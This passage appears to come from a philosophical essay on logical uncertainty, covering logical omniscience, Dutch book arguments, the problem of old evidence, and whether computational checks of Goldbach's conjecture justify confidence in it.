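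If she now reads the statistics and corrects her prior, her posterior rises to 0.50. She has removed one of her two departures from the ideal but is now much further from the right answer. Staffel's result gives her no reason to avoid this correction, because her credences in the disease and in its absence add up to 1 before and after the change. She could discover the problem by checking her past diagnoses against what later happened to the patients, since far fewer than half of those with two positive results would turn out to have the disease.

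## Must a rational believer already know every logical truth?

The axioms of probability require logical omniscience, meaning certainty about every logical truth. They also constrain people who aren't quite certain of Peano arithmetic (PA). A proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, and the theorem must be at least as probable as the conjunction of those axioms. Someone who gives that conjunction a credence of 0.99 must therefore give at least 0.99 to every theorem that follows from it, however long the proof.

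Dropping the rule that logical truths have probability 1 would not remove this demand, because the addition rule still applies to statements that are logically inconsistent with each other. Someone who assigns probability 0.6 to each of two conjectures breaks the axioms if the conjectures are inconsistent, even if nobody has noticed.

The demand that a rational believer be certain of every logical truth looks too strong even in small cases. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a student who has just learned to use truth tables and meets Peirce's law: if "if p implies q, then p" is true, then p is true. A table with four rows shows that this holds whatever p and q are. The student is unsure when she starts and grows surer with each row. That seems reasonable, but the probability axioms require her to be certain before she starts the table.

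Gaifman and Snir's theory requires even more, because the same arithmetical statements are true in all its worlds. Its believer must therefore be certain of every arithmetical truth, including those that PA can't prove. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such credences.

### A bet on a digit of π

Leonard Savage raised the practical side of the problem in 1967. If someone has to risk money on a remote digit of π, the theory tells her to bet as if she knew the digit, so to comply she would have to calculate it. This would be foolish if the calculation cost more than she could win. (The 87,653rd digit is no longer remote, since a laptop can find it in under a second. The 10^100th digit is.)

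The best-known argument for the demand, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that only incoherent people can be led to accept a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

The argument begins by linking credences to prices. If someone's credence in a statement is p, they should be willing to pay any amount below p × $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if the statement is true. In Pettigrew's example, someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain should be willing to pay $6.49. This is an idealisation, because people also turn down bets when they dislike risk or distrust the seller, but it is harmless enough for small sums.

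The argument then assumes that if her credences commit her to each of several bets, they commit her to all of them together. The man who gave 0.6 to both heads and tails lost 20 cents by buying two tickets that each looked fair to him. Some philosophers reject this assumption because the first purchase may change what the second is worth. This objection doesn't apply to logical truths, where a single bet is enough to guarantee a loss.

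The next principle is that it is irrational for a believer to accept bets if refusing them would have left her better off in every possible world. Finally, the argument takes the possible worlds to be those that classical logic allows. De Finetti proved that, given these worlds, people avoid Dutch books exactly when their credences obey the axioms.

Suppose a woman gives credence 0.1 to the statement that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. Her credences require her to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is a 7, and $8.90 for a ticket that pays $10 if it is not. The digit is the same in every logically possible world, so one of these tickets loses in all of them. If a bookmaker sells her only that ticket, she is certain to lose what she paid.

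But the bookmaker has to know which ticket to sell the woman, because if he sold her both, she would pay $9.80 and collect $10. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ellery Eells for the objection that, to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, a bookmaker only needs to know some logical fact that the bettor doesn't. A bookmaker can exploit the man with the coin without knowing how it will land, and the man can find his mistake by adding 0.6 and 0.6, whereas the woman would find nothing wrong by inspecting her credences.

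Losing a bet on a horse race to someone who has already seen the result does not show that the bettor is irrational. A defender of the argument could answer that the horse might have lost, whereas the digit could not have been different. Pettigrew has an example that undermines this answer. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. Since they were the same man, it is impossible that Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not, so a bet on that combination could never have paid out. Yet someone who has not heard about the change of name may reasonably pay a few cents for it. So a bet that was bound to lose shows irrationality only if the bettor was in a position to tell that it would lose.

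James Joyce's 1998 argument uses accuracy instead of money, but it has the same weakness. Suppose the woman gives credence 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits and the true one is 7. If we again measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, her score is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. Giving 1 to "7" and 0 to the rest would score 0 in every logically possible world, so it is more accurate than her credences in all of them. But she has no way to tell which of the ten such assignments scores 0.

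One response is to restrict the bookmakers. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, proposes a theory of fair bets on unproved statements and discusses models of arbitrage in which the traders have limited computing resources. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar restriction in their "logical inductors", which a later section describes.

### Hacking's possible worlds

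Ian Hacking answered in 1967 by changing the set of worlds in which the sure loss has to occur. He counted as possible for a person any world she had not yet ruled out. Pettigrew, who develops the idea, says that she can rule out a world by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Someone who has never thought about prime numbers may not have ruled out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. Such a world is logically impossible but still "personally possible" for her.

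The betting and accuracy arguments also work for these worlds, and they lead to a weaker rule, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", a person's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in her personally possible worlds, with the same weights for every statement. The woman with ten possible digits satisfies this rule, since giving each of the ten worlds a weight of 1/10 yields her credences.

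Pettigrew shows how the rule becomes stricter as someone reasons. Let C be the sentence "A or B", and suppose a man hasn't noticed its form and treats A, B and C as unrelated. All eight combinations of truth and falsehood are then personally possible worlds for him, so the rule allows any credences, such as 0.6 in A and 0.2 in C. Once he notices that C is "A or B", only four worlds remain, and his credence in C must be at least as high as his credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If he then discovers that A and B conflict, he rules out one more world, and his credence in C must equal that sum, as the ordinary addition rule requires.

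So Hacking requires a person to be certain of logical truths, and to add the probabilities of inconsistent propositions correctly, only when she has taken in the relevant logical facts. Sinan Dogramaci has objected that this may leave no requirements, because any proposition could be one that somebody has not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that no single requirement applies to everybody, and that each person is still bound by what she has worked out. Pettigrew has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he would be irrational if a lapse left him with credence 0.5 in it.

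A similar problem arises if a statement can be true in all of a person's personally possible worlds without her realising it. Pettigrew denies that this can happen, because a world leaves the set only when her own thinking has ruled it out. This is less obvious than he suggests, since a person can rule out one possibility on Monday and another on Friday without ever putting the two together.

Garrabrant and colleagues identify a more serious gap in Hacking's rule. It relaxes the entailment rule until a person has proved the implication, but does not specify what she should believe before then. It would permit her a credence of either 0.1 or 0.9 that the remote digit is a 7.

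### Evidence that everyone already had

In 1980 Clark Glymour described another form of this problem, which Bayesians call the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 seconds of arc a century. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, gave the observed figure, and physicists count this among the best early evidence for the theory. But Einstein had been certain of the figure for years, and conditionalising on a certainty changes no credences, so the figure can't raise the probability of the theory.

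In 1915 Einstein learned that h implies e. A coherent person would have seen this as soon as she understood the theory. Daniel Garber therefore proposed in 1983 that Bayesians should represent the discovery itself as evidence. He added sentences of the form "h implies e" to the language as new atomic sentences. The probability axioms treat an atomic sentence as an unanalysed unit, like "it is raining", so a person may be unsure of it. Garber's main condition was that if h and "h implies e" are both true, then e is true.

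The extra sentence is necessary because Einstein was already certain of e. Pettigrew points out that we might try to describe Einstein's discovery as ruling out the world in which h is true and e is false. But Einstein already gave that world no credence, so ruling it out would have changed none of his credences.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Write i for "h implies e", and let e be certain.

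| | i is true | i is false |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| h is false | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The theory h has a prior of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and i has a prior of 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. When the calculation succeeds, ordinary conditionalisation on i raises the credence in h to 0.15/0.23, or about 0.65. Had it failed, conditionalisation on not-i would have lowered the credence to 0.05/0.77, or about 0.06.

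However, the rise comes entirely from the choice of numbers, which make i likely if h is true (0.15 out of 0.20) and unlikely if h is false (0.08 out of 0.80). If the four numbers were 0.02, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.56, the credences would still satisfy Garber's condition, but the same discovery would lower the credence in h from 0.20 to 0.08. Garber proved that learning an implication can raise the probability of a theory, not that it must or that it should have done so for Einstein.

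*Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey's paper in the same volume as Garber's, added assumptions that guarantee the rise in credence. Suppose Einstein would still give his theory 0.2 if he learned only that it made some definite prediction about Mercury, and that he thinks such a prediction has a one-in-three chance of matching the known figure. A prediction that missed would refute the theory, so all of the 0.2 falls within the third of cases where the prediction matches. Learning that it does match therefore raises his credence to 0.2 ÷ 1/3 = 0.6. The assumption that his credence would stay at 0.2 on learning only that the theory makes a definite prediction is doubtful, because such a prediction can turn out to be wrong. Someone who thinks that most such predictions fail may have to lower her credence on learning that the theory makes one.

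John Earman objected in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that this approach changes the question. Glymour asked whether Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, whereas Garber's account is about whether discovering an implication raised somebody's credence. Suppose a student learns the theory and the Mercury calculation from the same page of a textbook. She never had a credence in the theory without knowing that it implies Mercury's orbit, so no discovery raised her credence, but the orbit still supports the theory for her. The difficulty is even clearer when a scientist builds a theory to fit a known fact.

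Two papers published in 2015 were attempts to do better. In one, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced "h implies e" with "h adequately explains e" and added a rival theory that might also explain e. They assumed only that some credences in h are higher than others. Suppose that a physicist's credence in h would be 0.5 if h alone explained e, 0.3 if both theories did, 0.2 if neither did and 0.05 if only the rival did. If she learns that h explains e, her credence will be some average of 0.5 and 0.3. If she learns that it doesn't, her credence will be some average of 0.2 and 0.05. The first average is higher whatever the weights, so learning that h explains e must raise her credence in h.

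This approach needs no theory of implication and very little arithmetic. But the comparisons come close to assuming the result, since they already include the claim that explaining the known figure supports a theory. A sceptic might also question the assumption that h is at least as probable when both theories explain the figure as when neither does, because a rival that explains the figure competes more strongly with h.

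Jan Sprenger used the credences someone would have if she did not take the evidence e for granted. Statisticians routinely reason this way. Someone who has watched a coin land heads ten times is certain of the result, but she still gives ten heads a probability of 1/1024 if the coin is fair. She is calculating what to expect if the hypothesis is true, without using her knowledge of the result.

Credences of this kind can explain where the favourable numbers in the table might come from. Suppose that, before taking e into account, a physicist gives the theory 0.2 and i 0.5, and regards them as independent. If h and i are both true, e is certain. Otherwise e has a probability of 0.1. Taking e into account then gives

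p(h | e) = 0.11 / 0.19 ≈ 0.58

and learning i as well raises this to 0.10/0.14, or about 0.71. If i turned out to be false, the credence would fall back to 0.2. The truth of the theory and its implying e were unconnected at first. They become connected because e is true and a true theory that implies e would account for it.

This also partly answers Earman's objection. Someone who has always known both e and i can still compare 0.71 with the 0.2 that she would give the theory if she set e aside, and treat the difference as the support that Mercury provides. The drawback is that nobody actually holds these credences. If Einstein had never heard of Mercury's orbit, he might have worked on a different theory. Sprenger's approach works best if we read the numbers as part of a statistical model, in which p(e | h) measures how strongly h predicts e, rather than as a record of what anyone believed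 or would have believed.

None of these repairs gets rid of logical omniscience entirely. Garber's believer must still be certain of every truth of propositional logic. If the wiring of the lamp with 300 switches is written out as a formula, and every setting leaves the lamp lit, the believer must be certain of that without trying any of the settings.

### Easy steps and long proofs

If we hold people responsible for every logical step that anyone can see, which is more than Hacking did, we end up requiring omniscience after all. Suppose that p(A) may not exceed p(B) whenever B follows from A in one obvious step. A proof with a million obvious steps then yields a chain of a million inequalities from the axioms to the theorem, so the theorem must be at least as probable as the axioms.

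Theories that use impossible worlds have the same problem. These are worlds (or descriptions of worlds) where some contradiction holds, and the theories represent a person who is ignorant of logic as someone who leaves such worlds open. If a theory accepts every impossible world, she may be ignorant of anything, including that "p and q" implies p. To prevent this, we could exclude the blatantly contradictory worlds and keep only the subtly contradictory ones. But if we do this by requiring each world to contain whatever follows in one obvious step from what it already contains, then it must also contain whatever follows in any number of steps, which makes every contradiction blatant.

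Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring avoid this problem by representing the reasoning itself. Their theory keeps the impossible worlds and adds an account of what a person can infer with limited resources. Someone who can carry out ten steps of inference is responsible for what she can derive in ten steps from her current beliefs, but not for what would take ten more. She need not be certain of distant theorems, but she must still obey the laws of probability wherever she can make the relevant inference. They object that Hacking's account doesn't say what ordinary people can and can't infer.

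In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed a different answer, in which a person with limited deductive resources works with a limited set of sentences, and her credences must respect only the deductions she can carry out within that set. She must respect a short proof if every line of it is in the set, but a proof that needs any other sentence doesn't constrain her credences. The million-step chain therefore doesn't constrain them, because most of its steps are sentences she has never considered.

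If the stock contains Goldbach's conjecture, some of its instances, and the steps that derive those instances from it, her credence in the conjecture can't exceed her credence in any of those instances. It may otherwise lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even if PA proves or refutes the conjecture. But a finite stock can contain only finitely many instances, so it can't express the limit in Gaifman's own condition. When she thinks further and enlarges the stock, it may include a deduction it lacked before, and her old credences may then have to change. Pettigrew also doubts that all of a person's logical reasoning at a given time has to take place within one restricted language.

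Robert Stalnaker's strategy keeps the axioms but reinterprets what it means to be ignorant of a logical truth. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) describes its two parts. The first is that mathematical knowledge is at bottom knowledge about language, so a woman who doubts a theorem is unsure whether a certain sentence expresses a truth. The second is that ordinary minds are fragmented, so she may hold two premises in separate compartments and never combine them.

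Neither part is enough alone. The meaning of a long sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together, so someone who knew all the rules of the language, and everything that follows from them, would know which mathematical sentences were true. Only fragmentation can explain how someone knows the rules but misses the consequence. Fragmentation may well describe how people forget and overlook things, but it is a less natural description of a mathematician who has all the axioms in view and still can't see whether they imply Goldbach's conjecture.

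The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described the general difficulty in a 2026 blog post. Standard Bayesianism assumes that a person can instantly access everything in her mind. A more realistic theory would drop this assumption, ideally without making assumptions about how her mind stores information, but he thinks it isn't obvious that such a theory exists. Perhaps the facts about what people overlook have no simple pattern at the level at which Bayesians describe the mind.

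### When ignorance is a fault

Pettigrew uses a theorem of I. J. Good's to argue that people have reason to think even if logical ignorance can be rational. Hacking had already used the theorem for the same purpose. According to the theorem, a person who will later choose between options can expect to do at least as well if she first receives free information and conditionalises on it, and strictly better if the information might change her choice.

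Calculation takes time and effort, which we can weigh against its benefit. Suppose someone offers Savage's bettor $10 for naming a digit of π. If she guesses, she can expect to win $1, and if she calculates the digit, she wins $10. Calculating is therefore worth $9 more to her than guessing, and she is open to criticism if she skips a calculation when the time and effort are worth less to her than that. She should use the laptop to find the 87,653rd digit but guess the 10^100th. The bet seemed to be a counterexample to Bayesianism, but on this account it is an ordinary problem in decision theory.

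The theorem also has a version for accuracy. She expects that calculating the digit would cut her inaccuracy from 0.90 to 0. How much effort this is worth depends on how much she cares about being right, and Pettigrew lets her decide how to weigh accuracy against effort.

Pettigrew's standard varies with the person. He has taught logic for years, so he could confirm one of De Morgan's laws with almost no effort and would be irrational to doubt it. A student in the first week of the course would need far more effort and may reasonably remain unsure. The standard also doesn't require drawing a line between blatant and subtle contradictions. But weighing the effort against the benefits is itself reasoning that takes time, so Pettigrew's bettor faces the same regress as anyone who tries to work out how long to think.

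A being with no limits on calculation or memory could learn logical truths without effort, so Good's theorem would require it to be logically omniscient. Observations might still take effort, so it could reasonably remain ignorant about ravens. Pettigrew thinks this explains why philosophers have found omniscience a natural ideal for logic but an absurd one for facts about the world. His own account uses propositional logic, where a truth table can always determine whether a statement is a logical truth. The ideal is harder to reach in arithmetic because, by Turing's theorem, even a computer with unlimited speed and memory couldn't sort all statements of Goldbach's type into true and false.

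### Updating on a piece of logic

Pettigrew also says how credences should change when someone learns some logic. If she already has a credence in the sentence she learns, such as Garber's "h implies e", she should conditionalise on it. Often she learns something that she had no sentence for, as when the man noticed that C was "A or B". She should then remove the worlds this rules out and scale up the weights of the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Pettigrew calls this superconditioning, and he shows that anyone who plans to update differently is open to a Dutch book made up of bets placed before and after the learning.

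In one of his examples, a woman who knows what "or" means has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". The only weights that fit are 2/12 for the world where both are true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If she learns from a truth table that A and B can't both be true, she removes the 2/12 and divides the other weights by 10/12. Her credences become 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B".

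In other cases her credences do not fix the weights, so the rule permits many different answers. Universal statements are an example. Pierre de Fermat conjectured in the seventeenth century that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. Imagine a woman who gives this conjecture credence 0.6 but gives only 0.5 to "4,294,967,297 is prime", because she hasn't noticed that this number is 2^32 + 1, the case n = 5. Her credences violate the entailment rule, but so far they satisfy Personal Probabilism.

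Then she notices. She has to strike out the worlds in which the conjecture is true and the number isn't prime. Nothing in her two credences says exactly how much weight those worlds had. It was at least 0.1, since the conjecture had 0.1 more credence than the instance, and at most 0.5, since that was her whole credence that the number wasn't prime. If it was 0.1, her new credence in the conjecture is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If it was 0.5, the new credence is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Pettigrew's rule accepts both values and everything in between. (Leonhard Euler settled the matter in 1732, when he found that 641 divides the number.)

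After that she obeys the entailment rule for this instance, and she will come to obey it for each further instance she connects with the conjecture. She still has no reason to obey the Gaifman condition. Even if she reflects on the word "every" and rules out all worlds where every instance is true but the conjecture is false, a Dutch book of finitely many bets can involve only finitely many instances. Her credence in the conjecture may therefore stay well below her credence in every finite collection of its instances.

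She was also free to choose her starting value of 0.6. For the remote digit of π there is at least an obvious reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, because about a tenth of the known digits are 7s and we know of nothing special about this one. Garrabrant and colleagues include among their requirements for a theory of logical uncertainty that someone with no better information should go by how often similar claims are true. Neither Hacking's rule nor Pettigrew's requires this, and for a conjecture like Fermat's it isn't clear which claims count as similar.

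## Do checked cases make an unproved mathematical statement more probable?

Programs have tested Goldbach's conjecture on about 2 × 10^18 even numbers, and every one is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians are very confident that the conjecture is true, but it is unclear how much of that confidence the tests can justify. The question arises only for reasoners who are not logically omniscient, since a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic would already be certain of every test result.

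### The record

The peer-reviewed record for checking Goldbach's conjecture was still 4 × 10^18 in September 2026, according to *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reached it in 2012, using about 782 years of processor time across many computers. For each even number, their program looked for two primes that add up to it, with one as small as possible, and that smaller prime was never above 9,781. They repeated the calculation for all numbers up to 4 × 10^17 and for some later intervals, according to *Goldbach conjecture verification*, so most of the range was checked only once.

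The preprint *Empirical Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025) reports no exceptions up to 6 × 10^18. It has not been peer reviewed, and it uses probabilistic primality tests, which can mistake a composite number for a prime. Gridbach, a project that spreads the work over many computers, also claims to be extending the record.

A checked case is partly evidence about hardware and software, because a program that marks the primes wrongly may accept a pair of numbers that aren't both prime. Llorente-Saguer's own check goes only to 10^13. He found two faults in the first version of his program, withdrew some of his results and reran the check.

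### Are small numbers a fair sample?

Suppose someone who knows no trigonometry tests the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 on 4 × 10^18 random angles. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, expects most people to find this evidence stronger than the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, even if they know nothing else about either statement. The angles come from the whole range, while the even numbers tested for Goldbach's conjecture all come from the beginning of an infinite list.

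Gottlob Frege had made a similar point in 1884. He wrote that one place or time is as good as another for an ordinary induction, but a number's position in the series affects its properties. Carnap's symmetry condition is inappropriate for numbers because 7 and 8, unlike two ravens, are not interchangeable.

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007) that checking cases alone gives a universal statement about numbers no support, because the checked cases are a biased sample. He called a number "minute" if people can write it down in ordinary decimal notation, with exponents allowed but not exponents of exponents. Every case that anyone will ever check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. This biases the sample because a number's size is known to affect its properties. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight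 prime factors, and primes and squares become rarer as numbers get larger.

Sean Walsh and Dan Waxman replied that science has the same problem, because everything we observe is close to us in space and time. Baker answers that closeness to us depends on the observer, whereas smallness is a property of the number itself. We also know that size affects how numbers behave, and have no comparable reason to think that distance affects how ravens behave. I think Baker has the better argument here, but he has since abandoned his conclusion for another reason.

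Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), still holds that the sample is biased, but now argues that the bias helps. A thousand professional athletes test a claimed limit on human endurance better than a thousand people picked at random, because the athletes are more likely to break it. Small numbers are similarly good tests, because they include the first case of almost every important property and combine properties in unusual ways. For example, the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144. Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude the smallest even number, 2, because it fails there.

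This is a good argument for testing the first thousand numbers, and Baker claims little more than that. But he admits that it doesn't suit every conjecture. The smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways is 87,539,319. Nobody should have taken the absence of such numbers from the first thousand as evidence that none exist, because larger numbers have more cubes below them to combine.

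Paseau gives a more general argument using the product rule from the discussion of Carnap. He divides the numbers into equal blocks and considers, for each block, the credence that it contains no exception given that the earlier blocks contain none. If the Gaifman condition holds, credence in the universal statement is the product of these credences, which can be above 0 only if they tend to 1. So only finitely many later blocks can look riskier than the first. In his example, a person's credence in the universal statement rises from 0.7 to 0.701 when the first block passes, and at most 248 other blocks can then be riskier. Paseau thinks this counts against the view that small numbers deserve special distrust. A sceptic could still think that no single block is representative, wherever it lies.

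The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because the first block accounted for only about half of one per cent of the person's initial doubt of 0.3. Even when a block is among the riskiest, nearly all the doubt can lie in the others.

Checking cases is far more useful when a theorem limits where exceptions can be. Ivan Vinogradov proved in the 1930s that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One of the first explicit bounds for "sufficiently large" was 3^(3^15), a number with nearly seven million digits. Only finitely many cases then remained open, and Harald Helfgott proved them in 2013.

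### Patterns that failed late

In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of each number, with repetitions, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He checked every n from 2 to 1,500 and found that at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd count. Up to 100, for instance, 51 do. He conjectured that this holds for every n from 2 onwards. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails for some n, and R. S. Lehman found a failure at 906,180,359 two years later. Baker reports that Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that the first failure is at 906,150,257.

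The closely related Mertens conjecture concerns whole numbers that aren't divisible by any square greater than 1. Under the conjecture, for every n above 1, the count of such numbers up to n with an even number of prime factors differs by less than √n from the count with an odd number. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without exhibiting a counterexample.

The most extreme case concerns the number of primes up to x. A standard estimate is the logarithmic integral, the area under the curve 1/ln t from 2 to x, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the integral gives about 78,627. The estimate was too high in every case anyone had checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that the number of primes eventually exceeds it. Paseau says this first happens no later than about x = 1.4 × 10^316. If it first happens near that bound,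 someone who checked every number up to 4 × 10^18 would have covered less than one part in 10^297 of the way.

Each of these three patterns requires a running total to stay on one side of a line. The total keeps fluctuating as the numbers grow, so later cases are no less likely to fail than earlier ones. Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, requires every even number greater than 2 to be the sum of at least one pair of primes, and larger even numbers tend to have more such pairs. If that trend continues, a counterexample was most likely to appear among the small cases, which have already been checked.

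### Treating the primes as random

There is a simple reason to expect the trend to continue. By the prime number theorem, about one number in every ln n is prime near a large number n. Near 4 × 10^18 it is about one in 43. An even number n splits into two parts in n/2 ways. If we treat the two parts as unrelated random numbers, each prime with probability 1/ln n, then

expected number of prime pairs = n/2 × 1/(ln n)² = n / (2 (ln n)²)

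At 4 × 10^18 this is about 1.1 × 10^15. If the pairs are also independent and the expected number is m, the chance that n has no pair is about e^−m.

| Even number n | Expected pairs | Actual pairs | Chance of no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 28 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 127 | 2.5 × 10^−26 |

Taken literally, this would make an exception below 300 almost certain, so the small cases needed checking. But the chance of an exception shrinks so fast that the chances for all even numbers above 10,000 add up to only about 3 × 10^−24. For even numbers above 4 × 10^18, the total is one divided by a number with about 470 trillion digits.

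The expected counts in the table are too low, mainly because they ignore parity. If n is even and p is an odd prime, then n − p is odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. In 1922, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a formula that accounts for this and for divisibility by 3, 5 and every other prime. For large n, it multiplies the crude count by at least 1.32, or by at least 2.64 if n is a multiple of 3.

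The corrected formula is very accurate. *Goldbach conjecture verification* compares a refined version of it with the actual counts, treating 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 as separate sums. Up to 2^40 (about 10^12), the two never differ by more than 401,900. Counts near the top of that range are about two billion or more, so the error there is at most about 0.02 per cent.

For an even number n, Llorente-Saguer's program tries small primes p in order until n − p is prime. If n − p is as likely to be prime as a random odd number of its size, this should take about 13.8 tries on average near 10^12, and the program took 15.4. Divisibility by 3 explains most of the gap, because even numbers that aren't multiples of 3 have fewer pairs of primes that add up to them and so need more tries.

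### How the estimates go wrong

The crude formula is completely wrong for odd numbers. It gives the same 10^15 pairs near 4 × 10^18, but an odd number n has at most one. If two whole numbers add up to an odd number, one of them is even, and the only even prime is 2, so the only possible pair is 2 and n − 2. The number 27 has no pair because 25 isn't prime.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use a similar example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the primes behave as the estimate supposes, a particular stretch may by chance contain a few more or fewer than expected, and a probability like 3 × 10^−24 measures only this kind of uncertainty. The other kind, which they call defeasibility, is that someone may notice a connection that overturns the whole estimate.

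Fermat's last theorem has examples of both. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If we treat "is a sum of two nth powers" and "is an nth power" as independent, the chance of any solution is about 2.8 per cent for fourth powers and 0.14 per cent for fifth powers. All exponents from 6 upwards together add 0.005 per cent. Christiano and colleagues then revise the figure for fourth powers as they take more facts into account. Checking one small case lowers it to 2.3 per cent. Multiplying any solution through by a whole number gives others, and allowing for this lowers the figure to 1.4 per cent. Allowing for the way fourth powers cluster raises it to 1.7 per cent, and allowing for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent.

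For cubes, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. It predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0.

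Pólya's conjecture also had a heuristic argument behind it. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors, namely one, so if composite numbers are equally likely to have an odd or an even number, numbers with an odd count should stay in the majority. But of the composites up to 100, 48 have an even number of prime factors and only 26 have an odd number, which almost cancels the lead from the 25 primes.

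Sometimes the heuristic succeeds where enumeration misleads. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fourth power is the sum of three others. Small cases agree with him, while the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

### Looking for a rule

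Mathematicians decide informally which of these arguments to trust. Christiano and colleagues, who hope eventually to reason in this way about neural networks, ask whether a program could do it. They call such a program a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. They want it to have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
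- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Any proof that X is at least 0 has a counterpart among the arguments, and once the estimator has that argument, its estimate of X is at least 0 whatever else it is given.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

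They knew of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each get an estimate of 1/2, so the four estimates add to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1, so the total should be 1.

Another candidate estimates how often a logic circuit outputs 1 by treating the inputs to every gate as independent. In one example, two of the gates share an input, so the method gives 30/64 when the true frequency is 1/4. A variant that keeps track of selected correlations often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

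The central difficulty is that the fourth and sixth properties are informal, since they depend on what counts as "irrelevant" or as a "reason". We corrected the Goldbach estimate by adding the fact that all primes but one are odd and otherwise treating the primes as random. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone who may add any provable fact about the primes in this way can reach any conclusion she likes. A satisfactory rule would have to allow the correction for parity but exclude facts chosen to reach a desired conclusion.

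They don't require every new argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Evidence can mislead a Bayesian in the same way, and someone who chooses which arguments to present can mislead an estimator on purpose.

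Later work has developed these requirements. A chapter of Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* studies linearity and respect for proofs for logic circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. An estimator would violate this requirement if it kept giving the crude count of Goldbach pairs even though it could calculate that the true counts are usually higher. The requirement resembles the rule that a Bayesian's credence today is the average of her possible credences tomorrow.

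### Which prior and which likelihood?

The heuristic argument gives a Bayesian a reason to think late exceptions improbable, which enumeration alone could not do. Under Carnap's rule, the doubts about successive ravens shrank too slowly to leave the law a positive probability, whereas the doubts about successive even numbers in Goldbach's conjecture shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Once someone has checked the even numbers up to 10,000, a Bayesian who fully accepts the presumption of independence should have a credence in the conjecture within about 3 × 10^−24 of 1.

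Nobody should accept it that fully, given what happened with the cubes. Suppose a woman has checked the numbers up to 10,000 and gives credence 0.95 to the hypothesis that the primes have no hidden structure that produces exceptions. She gives 0.05 to the hypothesis that they do. Under the first hypothesis, the probability of finding no exception up to 4 × 10^18 is practically 1. Under the second, it depends on where she would expect the first exception to be. If she thinks there is an even chance that it would have appeared by then, her credence in the conjecture rises to

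0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.974

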